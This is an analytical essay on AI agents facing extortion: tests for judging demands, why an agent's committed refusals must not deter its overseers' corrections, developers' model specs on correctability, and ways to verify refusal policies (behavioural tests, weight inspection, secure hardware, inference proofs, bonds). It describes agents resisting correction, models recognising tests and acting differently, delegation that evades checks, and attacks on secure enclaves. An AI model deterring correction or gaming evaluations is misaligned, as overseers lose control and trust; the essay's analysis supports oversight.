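The rule also fails to identify the thief's threat as extortion, because the thief can profit from carrying it out by selling the records for $50 if the shop refuses to pay. But suppose that stealing the records cost $70 and the ransom is $100. The thief then makes $30 if the shop pays and loses $20 if it refuses, so a known refusal policy would have prevented the theft. The agent should therefore ask whether the speaker's whole plan would have made sense if targets never conceded. However, this test handles the creditor's case worse than the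 rule does, because nobody lends to people who never repay.

**Violation of a right.** The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that a demand is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, often because the speaker would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The first part of this test gives the right answer for all four lawful demands.

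A rule of refusing only threats to violate rights fails when the harmful act is legal. Alice may have the right to spend $100 on truthful advertisements attacking Bob's business, even if her only aim is to make him leave the market. An inspector who is allowed to visit any shop could demand $100 to stay away. An agent that conceded to such demands would encourage extortion that stays within the law. Agents can also disagree about rights, and two agents that each refuse to give in to what they consider violations could make incompatible commitments.

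The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts of this kind have trouble explaining how coercion can be justified, as in law enforcement. This problem matters less for an agent, which only has to decide whether to refuse.

### Combining the rules

The three rules work better together, with one change to the third. The agent could ask whether the speaker has a right to what it *demands*, regardless of whether it has a right to carry out its threat. The creditor has a right to $1,000, the regulator to a safety notice, and the overseer to an honest agent. Alice has no right to Bob's market, and the inspector has no right to $100.

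The agent would then refuse on principle only if all three of these conditions held:

1. The speaker's plan would lose it money if targets never conceded.
2. Refusing would leave the target worse off than if the speaker had never contacted it.
3. The speaker has no recognised right to what it demands.

This gives the intended answer in all seven rows of the table. It doesn't catch the company that offered free hosting, or a competitor that would gain from harming the shop anyway. The agent would have to judge those demands on their costs.

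Extortioners would respond to any such rule by imitating its exceptions. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem with excusing people who do harm under coercion, since leniency makes yielding more reasonable and so makes coercion more rewarding. Excusing people who do harm because of a storm doesn't make storms more likely. If a forged invoice for $100 costs $1 to send, forging is profitable whenever more than one in 100 recipients pays. An agent therefore needs to check claimed debts against its principal's records and refer doubtful ones to a person. Current models may also need practice at this kind of judgement, since earlier ones often gave in even to pointless threats.

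### Why an agent must not deter its overseers

Wrongly refusing the supplier costs some money, but wrongly refusing an overseer could make the agent impossible to correct. Suppose that getting the agent to drop its false discounts is worth $100 to the company, and that shutting it down would cost $900 in lost work. If the company carries out every shutdown it announces, the deterrence threshold is

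900 / (900 + 100) = 90%.

An agent that obeyed 85% of corrections would cost the company an average of $50 per attempted correction, so the company would do better to leave the false discounts in place. The more useful the agent is, the more easily it can deter its overseers from correcting it, even if it usually obeys them.

A committed refusal is meant to hold even when giving in would look better at the time. This is useful against an extortioner but dangerous if the agent's goals are wrong, because the agent would then see correction as harm and resist it. The policy exists to protect what the principal values, which doesn't include keeping the agent running against the principal's wishes.

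### What the developers' documents ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, in a new section, OpenAI asks models to stay correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

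Models may still object. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, they should flag disagreements with decisions and any evidence that oversight has been compromised. They also shouldn't get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This last rule seems to forbid an agent from making its refusal binding by handing it to a program that its overseers can't stop.

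The new Spec also lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk, along with harmful instructions from users or developers and failures by the model itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. A stranger's agent is not part of this order, so a model has no duty to obey its demands.

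Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI as wanting its models to warn people about bad decisions without overruling them. If a user wanted to pay an extortioner, a model that followed this approach would advise against paying but would pay if the user insisted, so its refusal would be only as firm as the user's.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*. A rule would probably make it easier for other agents to predict a response to a threat than a description of character would. The constitution shapes training and is the final authority on what Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models, though some specialised models don't fully fit it.

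Neither company promises that its models behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". These documents are evidence of what the developers intend, so a threatener would still want to test the model.

### Keeping extortioners out of the exemption

If an agent always accepts correction from its overseers, an extortioner will want to pose as an overseer. Deception may well work better than threats, as it did against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the meeting experiment.

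The agent should therefore recognise an overseer by a channel or cryptographic key that its principal set up in advance, and ignore what a message claims about its sender. The Spec includes a similar precaution for payments. In an example Cornelißen describes, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

The exemption can also be narrow. Overseers need to be able to stop, correct and inspect an agent, but none of this requires the agent to send money to a stranger. An impostor who could only trigger a shutdown would gain nothing directly, though a competitor might still want the shop offline. If a day offline costs the shop $500, pausing for ten minutes to check a doubtful instruction costs about $3.50. But 144 false instructions would close the shop for a day, so the agent needs a way to block a sender that has failed the check.

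Human control weakens refusal in one respect, because a threatener who knows that the owner can order a payment will threaten the owner instead. This problem comes only from the power to order payments, not from the power to stop the agent, since a stopped agent pays nobody. An owner who wants a firmer policy could put the restriction outside the agent, for instance by using a bank account that delays large transfers for a week. The agent would then have no reason to resist anyone's instructions, and a threat demanding a large payment by midnight would still fail.

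### When a safeguard blocks a surrogate goal

Rules that protect oversight can also be too broad. For example, the ban on unapproved value changes would rule out surrogate goals. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's extreme example, a war between AIs has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to give approval. The Center thinks its proposed exception for such cases would add very little risk of the AI acquiring bad values.

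That may be optimistic for agents in less extreme situations. An agent that wanted to change its values could call the change a surrogate goal, and an extortioner could trigger the exception by cutting the agent off from its overseers. Loss of contact alone should therefore not be enough to justify the exception. Approving a surrogate goal before deployment would avoid most of this difficulty.

The three-step method tested on language models might not need an exception, because it rewrites the threat without changing the model's values. The model's overseers could read the rewriting instructions and switch them off. But a ban on any change in how an agent responds to threats would block this method too.

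## How another agent could verify a refusal policy

The threatener in the shop example stays away only if it is more than five-sixths sure of a refusal. To become that sure, it would want evidence for four claims:

- The policy exists, so something in the agent really makes it refuse.
- The policy governs the agent now acting, and not just a copy that the owner lets others examine.
- The policy will hold under pressure, when the attack is about to start and paying would be cheaper.
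- No successor, fellow agent or principal will pay in the agent's place.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, lists six ways AI systems could make commitments credible. They could become transparent to one another, submit to a more capable arbitrator, or pass trust along a network of agents that already trust each other. They could also set up simple automatic devices, delegate to an agent with different goals, or rely on repeated dealings in which others can punish a broken promise. Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in all six but thinks agents could combine them.

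The table compares the tools available in 2026 with the four claims.

| Tool | Policy exists | Governs the acting agent | Holds under pressure | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Partly | No | Only for pressures tested | No |
| Inspecting the weights | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, for a short public rule | Yes | Until the owner loads another program | No |
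| Proofs of inference | No | Yes, for each proven reply | No | No |
| Bonds and smart contracts | They supply a reason to refuse | Yes, if they cover its payments | Up to the size of the bond | Only if they cover every payer |
| Reputation | Partly | Weakly | Mostly at low stakes | Only if payments are public |

### Counting refusals in tests

The simplest evidence is a record of refusals. Suppose a threatener sends the agent *n* independent pretend threats. If the agent's true concession rate is *p*, it refuses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

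*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The deterrence threshold in the shop example is a concession rate of one in six, which gives an *n* of 16.4, so 17 refusals in a row put the agent's rate below the threshold with 95% confidence. If the agent concedes once, the threatener needs 27 tests in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 refusals in a row. A target needs about that much evidence when attacks are cheap. For example, if the flood of traffic costs $1, the threshold is just under 1%.

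The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the threats the agent will face. Seventeen versions of one mild demand don't show how the agent would respond to a severe one. In Payne's crisis games, for example, GPT-5.2 was no longer cautious under a deadline.

Tests are also a poor sample of an agent's behaviour if the agent can recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. Models' written output understates how often they recognise tests, because models that don't reason in writing mention being tested in under 1% of cases.

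More tests don't solve this problem. Suppose that out of 100 similar agents, 50 always refuse, 30 always pay, and 20 refuse only when they recognise a test. Testing soon exposes the 30 that always pay, but 20 of the remaining 70 (29%) would still pay a real threatener. That is well above one in six, so these agents can't deter the threatener however many tests they pass.

It is less clear how often models act on their suspicions, because *EvalDetectBench* measured only whether they can tell the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that mentioning being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also cites the case of an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The paper's instrument is meant to detect changes in a model's tendencies,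 which matters here because a record of refusals may not apply to the model's next version. The instrument measures test awareness but doesn't remove it.

A threatener could instead make real threats and back down whenever the agent refuses. It loses almost nothing by doing this, and the agent can't recognise the threats as tests because they are real. But such a threatener has no reason to share its results, so each new threatener may have to find out for itself whether the agent refuses.

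### Inspecting the weights

A threatener with access to a model's weights could look for the policy directly. Researchers can already find some relevant signals this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it studied distinguishes internally between tests and real use at some layers. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. After they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A threatener could use the same method to make its pretend threats more informative.

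Finding a signal for "this is a test" is much easier than showing that no input will ever make the agent pay. Leskelä doubts that even much more capable systems could read each other reliably, and points out that biologists still can't fully explain a worm with 302 neurons. An agent could also have set up something outside itself before the inspection, such as a second program that pays on its behalf.

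Another obstacle is that companies rarely share the weights of their best models. Sharing them would also let threateners search privately for wording that makes the agent concede.

### Secure hardware

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the refusal policy into a short public program that controls the agent's payments. Other agents can read the program, but they also need to verify that the live agent is using it.

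Secure hardware can show this. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer in which a program runs without interference from the machine's operator. It supports a procedure called remote attestation:

1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. When the program produces a reply, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a hash of the message and reply.
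3. The other agent checks the signature with a key from the chip maker or cloud company, and compares the fingerprint with one it computes from the published code.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It produces a signed statement that a particular guardrail, a program that screens what the agent does, ran before each reply, while keeping the agent's instructions and other private parts hidden. In simulated attacks, the check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply. Responses took 34% longer on average, and renting the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent. Checking a statement took five milliseconds.

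The attestation shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it works. One of the guardrails was a language model that caught only 54% of unsafe content. A fixed rule against paying unknown accounts would be more reliable, as long as the agent can't run commands that bypass it.

The same hardware can connect test results to a live agent. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside secure hardware and publishing signed results, so that users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. Its prototype used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

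Delegation can defeat these checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before the agent runs. In the paper's simulation, the system does this only when a request first arrives, so it does not check agents that receive the request later. An agent that refuses threats could therefore pass one to another agent that gives in.

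The hardware is also vulnerable to anyone who can open the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that takes three minutes and defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot, and must also control the operating system. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in a related attack, WireTap, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key and forge attestations.

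This is a serious weakness for a refusal policy because the owner who wants to be believed may also control the machine. An attestation from a computer in the shop's back room is therefore weaker evidence than one from a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they operate, a simple version of Leskelä's network of trust.

Attestation also covers only the program running at the time. Under pressure, the owner could stop that program and start one that pays. Keeping the key to the shop's account inside the protected program would make this harder, because a replacement couldn't use it. The owner could still shut the agent down, as human oversight requires, but nothing would stop them from paying from another account.

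### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Proofs of inference can show which model produced a reply without relying on a chip maker. The owner first publishes a commitment to the model, a short string of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each reply then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. In 2023, Sun and colleagues described methods that could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

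FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a processor widely used for AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). At that speed, proving 299 tests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 46 minutes. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. The method needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 341 times as much computation for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

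*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. It is designed for open models because repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights. A threatener could test its own copy of an open model as often as it liked, and would need proofs only to confirm that the shop was using the same model.

These proofs have gaps that matter more for threats than for most uses, because a refusal and a concession can differ by a single word. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the computation, but the default settings would let an owner replace almost half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. Lowering this allowance to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and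 could still let the owner change "no" to "yes".

The model covered by the proof can also differ from the one that was tested. FlashProve and *Sable* both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and *Sable*'s version of one model gives the same most likely token as the original only 86% of the time. A threatener therefore has to test the version the shop runs. The model's hidden instructions also affect its behavior, so Song proposes committing to them along with the weights.

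A checker that already has the weights can use methods that need far fewer resources. The one in *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests. But according to Song, such methods also require the full context of the conversation, which users of closed models don't have.

Even a perfect proof covers only what the model wrote. The shop could send a proven refusal and then pay by bank transfer.

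### Bonds and smart contracts

A bond gives the shop a reason to refuse. The shop deposits money that it will lose if it ever pays a threatener. Once a committed threat has arrived, paying saves the shop $400, so a bond of more than $400 makes refusal the better choice. A bond of $500, the full harm from the attack, is enough however small the demand is.

The bond has to be larger if the shop could pay in secret. If the shop had a one in four chance of being caught, the bond would have to be $2,000. If the attack would do $50,000 of damage, the bond would have to be $200,000 at the same odds, and tying up that money would cost $10,000 a year at 5% interest. A threatener that can do more harm than the bond was designed for can still make it worthwhile for the shop to pay.

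A smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and follows fixed rules, can hold the bond. If nobody can alter the contract, this improves on Schelling's bet with a third party, because a threatener can't pay anyone to release the shop. The contract should destroy the forfeited money or give it to someone unconnected with either side.

Smart contracts can reliably move money on their own blockchain, but they have no direct access to information from outside it, so someone has to report that the shop paid. The threatener has no reason to report its own success, and a competitor might report a fake payment to get the bond destroyed. Sun and colleagues warn that even a credible commitment can fail if its inputs don't match reality. They also note that penalties work poorly when one breach can be hugely profitable, and cite incidents in which this caused a loss of $20 million.

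A contract could instead control the shop's money and release it only to approved suppliers. Anyone could read the rule and see the balance without understanding the agent. But the rule wouldn't cover money the owner keeps elsewhere.

### Reputation and third parties

A reputation for refusing threats acts like a bond of uncertain size. If a record of refusals saves the shop $1,000 in future demands, the shop has a reason to refuse even when paying now would save it $400. But if an attack would cost $50,000, preserving that $1,000 benefit isn't enough reason to refuse.

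Leskelä thinks that good behaviour at low stakes reveals little about behaviour at high stakes. Almost any agent would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it plans to do later. As the stakes rise, agents may also expect fewer future dealings, especially if one of them could eliminate the others. Sun and colleagues point out that programs can take on many false identities, so a threatener may not know whether a record of past dealings belongs to one agent or includes dealings that copies of an agent staged with each other.

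Reputation has one advantage over inspecting the agent. If the reputation attaches to the business and all of the business's payments are public, it also covers the agent's successors and its principal.

Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a much more capable system that would check other agents' intentions without having to punish anyone. Several agents could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. Running it might take more resources than the benefits justify, and it would have to keep growing as the other agents became more capable. A network of trust would take fewer resources. If agents A and C can't verify each other but both trust B, then B can vouch for each to the other.

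### Promises that others can check afterwards

The form of a promise also affects how easily others can verify it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment ex post verifiable if others can detect a breach by watching what happens. They consider this close to necessary for a court or another outside party to enforce a promise. They study three types, which are disarmament (promises never to take certain actions), token games, and promises to act according to what one would have done by default.

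Flat refusal is a form of disarmament because the agent gives up the option to pay. If the agent promises never to pay, one visible payment proves that it broke the promise. The promise can also name every account the business controls, so that it would cover payments by the agent's successors and its principal.

Graded refusal seems much harder to check, because a single acceptance doesn't show whether the agent followed its policy. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players can use public random numbers to show that they followed an agreed lottery. An agent could announce that it will accept an offer of $4 out of $10 only if the next public number between 0 and 1 is below 0.83. Anyone could then check each decision without waiting for a long record of them.

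Promises about an agent's goals, including surrogate goals, are harder to verify. If Bob's agent is supposed to concede to 40% of threats to burn money, a single refusal is consistent with the promise. Six refusals in a row would be suspicious, since an agent that kept the promise would produce them less than 5% of the time, but a small reduction in the concession rate would be much harder to notice. To verify the goal directly, Alice would need to see how the agent makes decisions.

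Renegotiation programs depend on promises about what an agent would have done. These are even harder to verify, because the relevant situation never arises. For promises based on default behaviour, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can credibly reveal what they would have done.

### When threateners use the same tools

Every tool that makes a refusal believable can also make a threat believable. Suppose the shop has no refusal policy, an attack would cost it $500, and it thinks only 15% of threats like this one are real. It expects refusing to cost $75 on average, less than the $100 demanded, so it refuses. But if the threatener can prove that its attack program will run unless the shop pays, refusing is certain to cost $500, so the shop pays.

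The threatener also has less to prove. It needs to show that one program will carry out one attack at a particular time, while the shop has to show that no agent, successor or owner will pay, perhaps for years. A threatener that wants the money must also convince the shop that paying will stop the attack, but it can write that condition into the same program.

Leskelä expects verification to help cooperation more than extortion, because many methods require effort from both sides and a target has little reason to help someone prove a threat against it. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since they work for destructive threats but can't represent complicated trades. Quicker checks also weaken this protection. An agent could plausibly refuse to take a week to examine another system, but it would find a five-millisecond signature check harder to avoid. If the threatener is already committed,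 ignoring its proof doesn't prevent the attack.

Some tools can favour refusers because the people who operate them can turn threateners away. A court might enforce a company's promise not to pay ransoms, but Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write a binding contract to kill the hostages. Cloud companies could refuse to run attack programs on their secure hardware, and an arbitrator could refuse to certify extortion. Nobody can turn threateners away from a blockchain that accepts any program, or from secure hardware in their own building. Cloud companies will also miss some attack programs, because software that floods a site with traffic can look much like software that tests the site's capacity.
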